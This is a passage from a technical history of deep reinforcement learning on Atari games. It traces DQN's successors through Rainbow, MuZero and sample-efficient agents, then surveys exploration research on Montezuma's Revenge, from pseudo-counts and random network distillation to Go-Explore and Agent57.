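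Prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% on 49 games, and Double DQN's from 111% to 128% on 57. These figures are not comparable with those above, because the tests began from positions in a human expert's play, which is harder than starting each game afresh. Prioritised replay also made learning about twice as fast, and agents reached human level for the first time on Seaquest, where DQN had done so badly.

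Schaul and colleagues chose Atari games "because they are popular and contain diverse sets of challenges", and the choice affected what they could learn about their method. They had expected a version that used only the rank of each error to be more robust than one that used its size, but the two performed about equally well. They suspected that DQN's clipping had removed the outliers that would have made the two differ. They also tried a measure meant to ignore surprises due to chance. It showed no benefit, which they said might be due more to the games being nearly deterministic than to the measure itself.

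### Estimating more than one average

In Enduro, a driving game, steering left or right matters only when another car is close. DQN nevertheless has to learn a separate value for every action on every stretch of empty road. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the upper part of the network in two. One branch estimates V, how good the situation is, and the other estimates A, how much better or worse each action is than the rest:

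$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

If V is 10 and the second branch produces 3, 1 and −1 for three actions, the network subtracts their mean, 1, from each and adds V, giving final estimates of 12, 10 and 8. Without subtracting the mean, the network could add any amount to one branch and subtract it from the other without changing the estimates, and in practice it learned poorly.

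In this design, experience with any action improves the estimate of V, which all the actions share. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simple corridor where they could calculate the true values. With five actions, the new network learned about as fast as an ordinary one. It learned faster than the ordinary one when they raised the number to 10 or 20 by adding actions that did nothing. The design suits a joystick with 18 positions, many of them redundant in a given game.

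In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) of DeepMind made a more radical change by training the network to predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Suppose one route through a game returns 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always returns 4. Q-learning values both at 4 because their average returns are the same. The DeepMind agent, C51, can represent the difference because it assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10.

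To update the probabilities, the program takes the predicted distribution of returns for the next situation, multiplies each return by the discount factor, 0.99, and adds the reward. If the next situation is certain to return 2 and the reward is 1, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. There is no slot at 2.98, so the program puts 55% of the probability at 2.8 and 45% at 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98.

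C51 scored well above Double DQN, but it is not obvious why, because the agent still chooses the action with the highest average return and so appears to discard the extra information when it acts. Bellemare and colleagues thought that predicting the full distribution of returns made learning more stable, particularly while the agent's own policy keeps changing. Two years later, *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) described the theoretical case as comparatively scarce and noted that nearly all the supporting experiments came from deep reinforcement learning. By then, researchers had already improved on C51 without a full explanation of why it worked. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presented a version that fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns, and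 it outperformed C51 on the Atari games.

### Rainbow

By 2017 there were enough separate improvements to ask whether they added up. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent. Four are the ones above. The fifth, multi-step learning, builds the target from the next few actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate. Rainbow uses three:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 \max_{a'} Q(s_3, a')$$

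It then takes fewer updates for a reward to affect the estimated values of the actions that led to it. The sixth, Noisy Nets, replaces DQN's occasional random actions with noise inside the network, which training can reduce in situations the agent already knows.

The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games. For the first column of scores, each game starts from the beginning with a random number of idle moves, and for the second, it starts from a position in an expert's play.

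| Agent | Normal start | Expert's position |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| C51 | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames and passed the best final median of the other agents after 44 million. But every agent in the table did worse when it started from positions taken from a human expert's play, and Rainbow's median fell by 70 percentage points. Hessel and colleagues interpret this gap as a measure of how much an agent has adapted to its own usual route through a game.

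"Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested the parts of its agent by removing one at a time and retraining, a method called ablation. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect. It made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but then held the agent back, mostly on games where it was already near or above human level. Noisy Nets helped overall, though removing them slightly improved scores on some games. Removing the dueling network or Double Q-learning barely changed the median score.

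Rainbow's value estimates cannot exceed 10, the top of the range inherited from C51, but its actual clipped returns often did. Rainbow was therefore underestimating, so it gained little from Double DQN, which corrects overestimation. This doesn't mean that Double DQN had been a mistake, because an ablation measures only what a part adds when all the others are present. That can be much less than the part adds to plain DQN.

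The computing time required limited who could do this kind of work. A run of 200 million frames took about ten days on one graphics processor, so training the full agent once on all 57 games took about 570 processor-days. Training the six reduced versions as well brings the total to nearly eleven processor-years.

### Old problems and Atari problems

Most of the techniques combined in Rainbow are older than the ALE. Multi-step learning dates from 1988. Prioritised replay adapts a planning method from 1993, the dueling network has a forerunner from the same year, and work on the distribution of returns goes back to 1973. Researchers would probably have returned to these ideas once neural networks worked, whichever games they were using. The Atari suite gave them a way to rank the ideas, and evidence that some problems they had long worried about, above all overestimation, were serious in large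 networks.

Other problems came more from the benchmark. Reward clipping was a response to Atari's scoring, and C51's range of −10 to 10 suits only clipped rewards. Researchers then had to find ways of learning without clipping. Hessel and colleagues mention one, Pop-Art, which rescales the network's targets automatically. They also list methods that replace the fixed repetition of each action and the stack of four frames. In Rainbow, however, they kept DQN's clipping, action repetition and frame stacking to allow a fair comparison with earlier agents, which had all used them. They thought "exposing the real game to the agent" was a promising direction, but left it for later.

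### More machines and more play

A second line of work used more computers. DeepMind's Gorila, from 2015, spread DQN over 130 machines, with 100 playing and learning and 30 storing the shared network. On many games it reached DQN's score more than 20 times faster. Gorila's median score of 96% was below the 114.7% that Double DQN reached on a single graphics processor, though Gorila's mean was higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues cautioned that the two set-ups were too different for a direct comparison.

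In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) got much of the benefit of parallel play from one ordinary machine with 16 processor cores. Each core ran its own copy of the game, and all of them updated one shared network. The copies could be at different points in the game at any moment, so the training data were varied without any replay memory. Emulated games suit this approach because a second copy needs very little computing power.

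Dropping replay also allowed a different kind of algorithm. Replay feeds the agent moves from its own older policies, which Q-learning can use but many other methods cannot. The best agent in the paper, A3C, is an actor-critic: one output of the network, the actor, gives the probability of each action, and another, the critic, estimates the value of the situation. After a few steps of play, the program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

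$$A = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s_k) - V(s_0)$$

If the critic predicted 5 and the rewards plus the new estimate come to 8, the advantage A is 3, and training makes the chosen action more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely.

A3C beat the previous best Atari results in half the training time. Its learning-speed plots somewhat overstate its advantage over DQN, because they average A3C's best five of 50 runs with different learning rates, while DQN used one fixed setting. Mnih and colleagues used Atari to compare A3C with rivals, but Atari was no longer the only place to show that an agent worked. They also trained A3C on a driving simulator, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

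Engineering became a research subject of its own. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) kept the learning method largely unchanged and reported a significant speed-up from moving part of the work to a graphics processor. In 2018, DeepMind's IMPALA had many machines send their play to a central learner, which corrected for the slightly outdated policies that had produced it. Ape-X, from the same year, used hundreds of players to fill one prioritised replay memory. The thousandfold growth in training play over these years depended on a simulator that runs far faster than real time, and a laboratory with one robot arm could not have matched it.

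R2D2, which came next, combined scale with memory. DQN takes four frames as input, but R2D2 has a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Training it takes a lot of computation, because the network has to process a run of past images before it can estimate the value of the current one. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) calculates that each R2D2 update takes 15,360 passes through the image layers. An update uses 64 sequences, each with 40 images to warm up the memory and 80 to learn from, and two copies of the network must process all of them.

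Clark and colleagues' method, RISE, summarises past frames with a ready-made image-recognition network. Because the network's weights never change, the program can calculate each summary once and store it, which cuts the passes to 512 while giving the agent 160 past observations, or about 11 seconds of play. Adding RISE to a strong descendant of Rainbow raised its interquartile mean score, the average of the middle half of the results, by 35.6%. Clark and colleagues believe the combination is the strongest algorithm that can finish 200 million frames within a day on one high-end desktop computer. Rainbow had needed ten days. On Procgen, a later set of games with randomly generated levels, RISE helped in some games but made little difference overall.

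### Planning with a learned model

The search agents of 2013 scored highly because they could try out moves in the emulator before making them. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also looks ahead, but it plans with a model learned from experience instead of the emulator. It descends from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which plans using the rules of the game. MuZero has no access to those rules when it plans.

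MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns the recent screens into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions are promising. To choose a move, MuZero starts from the current hidden state and uses the second function to predict where different actions would lead, concentrating on those the third function rates as most promising. On Atari it runs 50 of these simulations per move. With 18 actions available, that is an average of fewer than three for each possible first move, so the search depends heavily on how well the third function identifies promising actions.

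The model is trained only to predict reward, value and good actions. It doesn't have to predict what the next screen will look like, so it can ignore scenery that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero beat R2D2's mean and median scores on the Atari suite, using eight of Google's specialised AI chips for training and 32 to play. It never did well on six of the games. The same program also matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, so the Atari scores were only half of the argument for it. They showed that it could handle raw images and frequent rewards.

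### Two hours of play

A person can become fairly good at most Atari games in an afternoon, a small fraction of DQN's training time. In 2019 a Google-led group introduced a test of this kind of fast learning, Atari 100k, which limits an algorithm to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames. That is just under two hours of play, one five-hundredth of the usual amount of training.

The group's own agent, SimPLe, alternated between playing the real game, training a network to predict the next frames and rewards, and practising inside the predicted game. Others soon showed that Rainbow, retuned for short training, could do about as well. EfficientZero, a 2021 variant of MuZero, then reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% under the same limit. The median is more informative because a few very high scores can raise the mean. In 2023, BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached human-level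 scores without planning, using a larger network and many more updates for each step of play. It belongs to the DQN family, so the refinements of 2015 to 2017 were useful under this limit too.

An emulator can produce another million Atari frames in minutes, so any limit on them is a rule of the test. In *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020) trace the scarcity of data to robotics, where each trial takes time and wears out the arm, and note that samples from games are often easy to obtain. An agent that has learned a model of its surroundings can practise against that model as often as needed. But a large network needs a great deal of data to become an accurate model, and small errors multiply as it predicts further ahead.

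Sample efficiency would have been a research problem even without the ALE. Atari 100k gave researchers a common test for it that was easy to run. It also let them rank methods, as the ALE had earlier done for overestimation. Because each run needs so little play, the benchmark suited universities better than the competition to train at larger scale, although some methods lose much of this advantage by using extra computation.

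The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed from 2019 on, also learn a compact model and train their policy on imagined sequences. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for Atari, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. To save storage, *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the replay memory with a chain of summaries, each covering several steps and starting where the last one ended. On twelve Atari games, this method performed as well as the usual memory while using a tenth to a fiftieth of the space.

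### Which techniques left Atari

DQN's replay memory is the most widely adopted of the parts described here. According to Panahi and colleagues, nearly every algorithm that learns from stored experience still follows the original design, including its one-million-step capacity and uniform sampling. Their examples include DreamerV3 and Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints. Prioritised replay was one of the two most valuable parts of Rainbow on 57 Atari games, but they describe it as having had only "limited success", and it evidently did not become a default elsewhere.

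Double Q-learning spread in an altered form. Nagarajan and colleagues note that two actor-critic methods, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, popularised a "clipped" version, which trains two estimates and uses the lower one. Both methods address the same overestimation that occurs in DQN, but in tasks where the agent sets forces or angles instead of choosing joystick moves.

In 2020 a team from Google and Loon, a sister company that used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access, reported in *Nature* that an agent using distributional learning could keep a balloon near a target. The balloon has no engine, so the agent can only move it up or down into winds that blow in a useful direction. Marc Bellemare, who had worked on both the ALE and C51, led the research. The project is good evidence that people and methods moved from Atari to a physical problem, but the problem was unusually similar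 to an Atari game, with few actions, a single score, and a simulator to train in. MuZero's first practical use was on a similar kind of problem. In 2022 DeepMind adapted it to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a YouTube video, which reduced the data needed by an average of 4% at the same quality.

The algorithm with the largest later influence was not a particularly good Atari player. OpenAI introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017, and tested it on simulated robots as well as Atari games. Like A3C, it is an actor-critic method that learns from fresh play. Its main addition is a limit on how far one round of training can change the policy. The program compares an action's new probability with its old one, and stops rewarding the change once the ratio ρ has moved too far:

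$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, if an action that worked well had a probability of 10%, raising that probability above 12% does not improve the objective any further. This makes it fairly safe to train on the same data several times.

OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human preferences, in the InstructGPT models of 2022 and then in ChatGPT. The language model's action is to produce the next piece of text, and the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On Atari, PPO "consistently falls short" of the best agents that use replay, according to Clark and colleagues, so anyone choosing an algorithm for language models by its Atari ranking would have picked a different one.

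Language-model training made little use of Double DQN, dueling networks and the other components of Rainbow. One likely reason is that a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next word, which makes it a policy that PPO can adjust directly. Q-learning would instead need a reliable value for each of tens of thousands of words, and would then choose the word with the highest value. PPO's success is limited evidence of the ALE's influence. Its direct predecessor, trust-region policy optimisation, also aimed to keep each policy change small, and simulated robots were as important to its development as Atari games were.

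The games still influence how newcomers learn the subject. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one chapter to DQN and the ALE and another to DQN's successors, with sections on Double DQN, prioritised replay, dueling networks, C51 and Rainbow. Bista recommends that readers mainly interested in language models read both chapters before the ones on human feedback and reasoning.

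## Montezuma's Revenge and the study of exploration

The techniques that raised DQN's scores on most Atari games helped little on Montezuma's Revenge. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps, and scores only through actions such as collecting keys and jewels, opening doors and killing the occasional enemy. In 2013, the ALE's designers described the game as far beyond their methods. From 2016 it became the main test of exploration, and many researchers judged new ideas by how far into the pyramid an agent got.

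### The first room

Panama Joe starts on a platform near the top of the first room, which has two locked doors. To reach the key that opens them, he has to climb down a ladder, get onto a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a skull that rolls along the floor, climb a third ladder and jump. He loses a life if he falls too far or touches the skull. The key is worth 100 points, the first the game offers. Joe then has to go back up and unlock one of the doors, which earns another 300.

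Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. If only one sequence worked, a player choosing evenly at random among 18 actions would have a 1 in 18⁷⁰ chance of finding it, or roughly 1 in 10⁸⁸.

Random players do find the key, because many different sequences work and several joystick positions often have the same effect. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They treat the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of passing each obstacle in turn. If a life under random play lasts about 100 steps, half a million steps contain 5,000 attempts. If the five obstacles are also equally hard, one success in 5,000 means that Joe passes each obstacle about 18% of the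 time. At one step every four frames, getting the key takes about nine hours of play.

Getting out of the room is harder still. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent escapes only once every few million steps.

### How a score of zero became a target

A random player would pick up the key about 100 times in the 50 million decisions of DQN's usual training. But DQN plays mostly at random only for its first 250,000 decisions, in which even a fully random player would get the key less than once on average. After that, it mostly follows value estimates that contain no information about the key. If it does get the key by luck, that event is one of a million records in its replay memory.

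In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) trained DQN on Montezuma's Revenge for 200 million frames as a baseline. It averaged zero points under standard conditions and 0.02 with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. The higher average is equivalent to collecting one 100-point key every 5,000 games. The usual human reference score is 4,753.

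DQN's score of zero made Montezuma's Revenge famous. In 2018 GamesBeat called it the only Atari title to have foiled DQN, although DQN had also done very badly on Private Eye and Gravitar. By then, Bellemare and colleagues had sorted the ALE's games by how difficult they were to explore. The hardest group, where rewards are sparse and simple random exploration fails, had seven games: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Montezuma's Revenge was practical to study because researchers could measure an agent's progress by counting the rooms it reached. The console stores the room number in one byte of memory, so they could also map everywhere the agent had been.

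Burda and colleagues pointed out that poor exploration only partly explained DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge. By 2018, several agents with no special exploration method reliably averaged about 2,500 points. They occasionally found the key by chance, as DQN could have done, and were better at learning from the reward.

### Pseudo-counts

An old way to direct exploration is to give the agent a bonus for reaching situations it has seldom seen. The bonus is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation, so it shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. This works in small problems, but in Atari games almost no screen appears twice. When the agent returns to the same spot in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the skull will have moved a few pixels. The screen therefore counts as new, and *N* is nearly always zero.

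Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has already seen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on it once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, they would be *N*/*n* and (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the total number of screens seen. Solving for *N* gives the pseudo-count:

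$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.0010 to 0.0011. The pseudo-count is 0.001 × 0.9989 / 0.0001, or about 10. If the probability doubles to 0.0020, the pseudo-count is only about 1, because the model still has a lot to learn about that screen. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact screen.

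The agent's bonus for each step was

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}}$$

The exploration bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. An agent that clips its rewards gets 1 for a key, the same as the total bonus for two completely new screens.

Before using the bonus, the team tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, went up for 250,000, and repeated the cycle. By the end it had been at the starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were well below the true counts, but they were close to zero the first time the chicken crossed, rose roughly in proportion to its visits, and stayed lower for the top than for the start.

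On Montezuma's Revenge, a Double DQN agent with the exploration bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, with sticky actions throughout. One of its five runs consistently scored 6,600.

Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues mixed the rewards the agent actually went on to collect into its learning target. Without this, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated and its scores fell. For A3C, an agent that learns from many copies of a game at once, the definition of an episode mattered even more. With the bonus and sticky actions, A3C averaged 143 points when training ended an episode at each lost life, as DQN's had, and 1,127 when it did not.

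### Random network distillation

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent for surprise. The program predicts what will happen next, and the agent gets a larger bonus where the prediction is wrong. This method has a well-known flaw called the "noisy TV" problem. An agent facing a screen of static can never predict the next image, so it can collect the bonus forever without learning anything.

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, avoided this by giving the program something else to predict. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared error:

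$$\text{bonus} = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the fixed network, *f̂* is the trained network and *s* is the screen. The fixed network's outputs are arbitrary, but the trained network predicts them accurately only for screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new place. The correct output depends only on the current screen, so chance events cannot keep the error high.

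The team also built a version that predicted the next screen's features instead, keeping everything else the same. On Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. Because of sticky actions, it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, so the doorway worked like a noisy TV. The agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no bonus.

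RND scored well above the human reference on average, without using demonstrations or access to the emulator's memory. Its best run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500. But most of the experiments used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play, nearly 20 times as much as the pseudo-count agent had used to score 3,439 points. The agent's value estimates also included bonuses from later games, but ordinary reward only from the current one. This was meant to keep the agent from becoming too cautious to attempt a dangerous jump into an unknown room.

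RND's results on the other hard games were mixed. It scored 1,859 on Venture, where PPO scored 0. On Private Eye, it scored 8,666 to PPO's 105, still far below the human reference of 69,571. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris. Neither agent found any treasure in Pitfall!, a jungle game with treasures scattered over 255 rooms.

The agents also seemed to pursue danger. Once they had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often spent their time jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to survive, so the bonus for them stays high.

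Finishing the first level requires planning that RND did not provide. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. Two locked doors block the final room, so the player has to save two keys and give up the immediate points for using them on doors that are easier to find. RND's bonus for saving the keys was too small, and its agents found the solution only occasionally, by chance.

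### Learning from human play

Other researchers avoided most of the exploration problem by using recordings of human play. Salimans and Chen recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent started each training episode from a saved point in the recording, rather than copying the moves. The first starting points were close to the end. Once at least 20% of the agent's attempts from a starting point matched the human score, the program moved that point a little earlier.

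To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent begins right in front of it and needs only one jump. It then starts halfway up the ladder, then on the far side of the skull, and so on back to the beginning of the game. At each stage it has already learned to play most of what follows. Salimans and Chen tested how much this shortens learning on the artificial task from the prioritised replay paper, where random play makes *n* correct choices in a row only once in 2ⁿ attempts. Working backwards takes on the order of n² steps, or about 256 when *n* is 16.

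The finished agent scored 74,500, partly by collecting diamonds that the humans had missed. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used 50 billion frames, equivalent to 26 years of play. The result depended heavily on the game behaving the same way every time, and with sticky actions the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall!.

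DeepMind's *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, also from 2018, trained a network to match up videos of the same game from different sources, using both picture and sound. It then rewarded the agent for following a single video. This method needed neither saved states nor a record of the human player's button presses. The agent passed the human reference score on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, even without any reward from the games. Salimans and Chen list its Montezuma score as 41,098.

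Burda and colleagues objected that none of these demonstration methods had used sticky actions, so an agent could do well partly by memorising a sequence of moves. A demonstration also shows the agent how to reach rewards, when the game was supposed to test whether it could find them by exploring. High scores from these methods are therefore evidence about learning from examples, but little evidence about how an agent could find the key unaided.

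### Go-Explore

In November 2018, a team at Uber announced much higher scores without any human play. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, blamed the weakness of earlier exploration bonuses on what they called detachment. For example, an agent might explore half of a maze to the west, wander into another to the east, and explore all of that one. By then it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the western maze, and it has already used up the bonuses along the way there.

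Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and treats all screens that shrink to the same image as one "cell". It then repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions from there.
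4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new route is better.

This phase uses no neural network and produces a list of button presses that works only if the game repeats exactly. A second phase therefore trains a network to play from the screen, using Salimans and Chen's backward method with Go-Explore's best routes as demonstrations.

The trained networks averaged 35,410 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts and a previous best of 11,347 for methods without demonstrations. The team then defined cells by Panama Joe's position, the room, the level and the number of keys he held, which they extracted from the screen with code written for this game. The average rose to 469,209. When the team extended the usual time limit, some networks scored over 2 million, beyond the human record of 1,219,200. On Pitfall!, where learning agents without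 demonstrations had never scored above zero, a similar version scored over 21,000.

Whether this counted as solving the game depended on what the game was meant to test. An agent that can jump back to any earlier state does not have to survive the trip there each time, and surviving that trip is much of the difficulty for other agents. Lehman and colleagues replied that the algorithm could replay the stored moves instead, since the game was deterministic. Loading states only made it faster, by a factor of 45 on the first level. They also argued that researchers train many robots in simulators they can reset at will, so it makes sense to find a solution first and make it robust later.

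The use of game-specific features is a more serious objection. Because the cell includes the number of keys, the archive stores "in this room with two keys" as a separate place, which is very close to a hint for the two-door problem that RND had failed to solve. On Pitfall!, the version with shrunken images found 22 rooms and no reward, partly because many of the game's rooms look identical. The score of 35,410 is therefore better evidence for the general method than the score of over 400,000.

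The first tests of the trained networks were also too easy. Lehman and colleagues varied the start of each game by up to 30 idle moves but did not use sticky actions. Salimans and Chen, whose method Go-Explore used to train its networks, had found that idle moves barely affected their agent, but that it lost most of its score with sticky actions.

The team answered these objections in stages. They soon added a discussion of randomness to the announcement. In their full 2019 paper, they tested with sticky actions and reported averages of about 43,000 points without game-specific features and over 650,000 with them. A version published in *Nature* in 2021 could also work without restoring saved states. It trained a network to return to a chosen cell by playing, and averaged about 98,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,000 on Pitfall! in randomised games. These results showed that returning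 and then exploring is useful even when the agent has to play its way back. Those runs still used hand-written features to define the cells, so the objection about game-specific knowledge remained.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

DeepMind's *Never Give Up*, from 2020, addressed a problem close to detachment. An ordinary novelty bonus disappears once a place is familiar, so the agent is no longer rewarded for returning, even if the place leads somewhere useful. *Never Give Up* adds a second novelty bonus that resets every episode. The agent stores a summary of each situation in the current game and receives a bonus for situations unlike those already stored, so even the first room earns a bonus again in each new game. RND supplies a long-term measure of novelty that can increase this bonus. The summaries come from a network trained to identify which action the agent took between two screens,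 which leads it to ignore things the agent cannot affect.

The Never Give Up agent trains a family of policies together, some mostly exploring and others mostly collecting points. It averaged about 8,400 points on Pitfall!, the first positive score on the game without demonstrations, saved states or hand-written features.

Agent57, which DeepMind presented a few months later, estimates the value of game reward and of novelty separately. A small program chooses which policy from the family to use, based on which has been earning the most points. Agent57 can therefore explore heavily in Montezuma's Revenge and very little in Pong. It was the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games in the standard set. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged about 9,400 points, above the reference of 4,753 but far below the 34,900 that Lehman and colleagues give for experts. The last game on which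 it passed the reference was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

### Do the bonuses help elsewhere?

By this time, scores on Montezuma's Revenge came from agents with different learning algorithms, amounts of training and rules about randomness. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared the bonuses by putting each into the same Rainbow agent, with sticky actions and 200 million frames of training. The paper first tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual. Marc Bellemare, whose pseudo-count paper had done much to make the game a target, was a co-author.

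The table gives average scores over five runs on the seven games in the hardest group. "Random moves" is Rainbow with DQN's simple exploration method, and "Curiosity" is a bonus for failing to predict the next screen's features. Noisy Nets adds noise inside the network and uses no bonus.

| Game | Random moves | Pseudo-counts | RND | Curiosity | Noisy Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
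| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

The bonuses made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, but RND did about as well as the older pseudo-counts. On the other six games, no bonus was clearly better than exploring with random moves, and on Gravitar all of them were worse. The scores on Venture show how much the rest of the agent matters. RND had looked impressive compared with a PPO agent that scored zero, but Rainbow scored nearly 1,600 with random moves as its only form of exploration.

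Ali Taïga and colleagues tested exploration bonuses on 60 games and found that those that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on other games. Pseudo-counts raised the score on Seaquest from about 16,000 to 27,000, but on Elevator Action the agent using them scored zero, compared with 76,000 with random moves. RND cut the score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675. Only Noisy Nets consistently improved scores across the whole set.

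Tuning on one unusual game might have made the bonuses too strong for the others, so the team retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. Scores rose on those five games but not on easy games outside the tuning set, so the choice of tuning game was only part of the problem. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

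The study tested only part of the original RND agent. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that it used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to the final score. Rainbow may also make bonuses less necessary, because its prioritised replay already returns to rare, surprising events. A bonus could still help a weaker learner.

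Even so, the results are strong evidence that researchers misjudged their progress by relying on a single game. Bellemare and colleagues had classified the seven games as hard because DQN failed on them. Better learning algorithms later did well on several without any new exploration method, while Pitfall! remained too hard for every exploration bonus. Montezuma's Revenge was therefore the only game in the group where a bonus clearly helped. Researchers tuned their methods on it and then reported the scores as progress in exploration, but Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better learning algorithms and longer training.

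*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presented a new way of estimating visit counts and found that all the exploration methods it tested on Montezuma's Revenge performed about equally well. When the researchers made sticky actions more frequent to separate the methods, theirs beat RND.

Researchers had been studying exploration through count-based and curiosity bonuses for years before the ALE existed. Montezuma's Revenge influenced which methods looked promising by favouring bonuses strong enough to drive an agent through a maze of deadly rooms, even though most other Atari games did not need such strong bonuses.

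### Wayfarer and what remains difficult

In October 2026 Lintunen and Machado, of the University of Alberta, presented Wayfarer, an agent that explores by learning skills that last several steps. Researchers call such a skill an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop. For example, the agent can choose "go down the ladder" as a single decision. Earlier researchers had often specified such skills by hand, but Wayfarer discovers its own while it plays.

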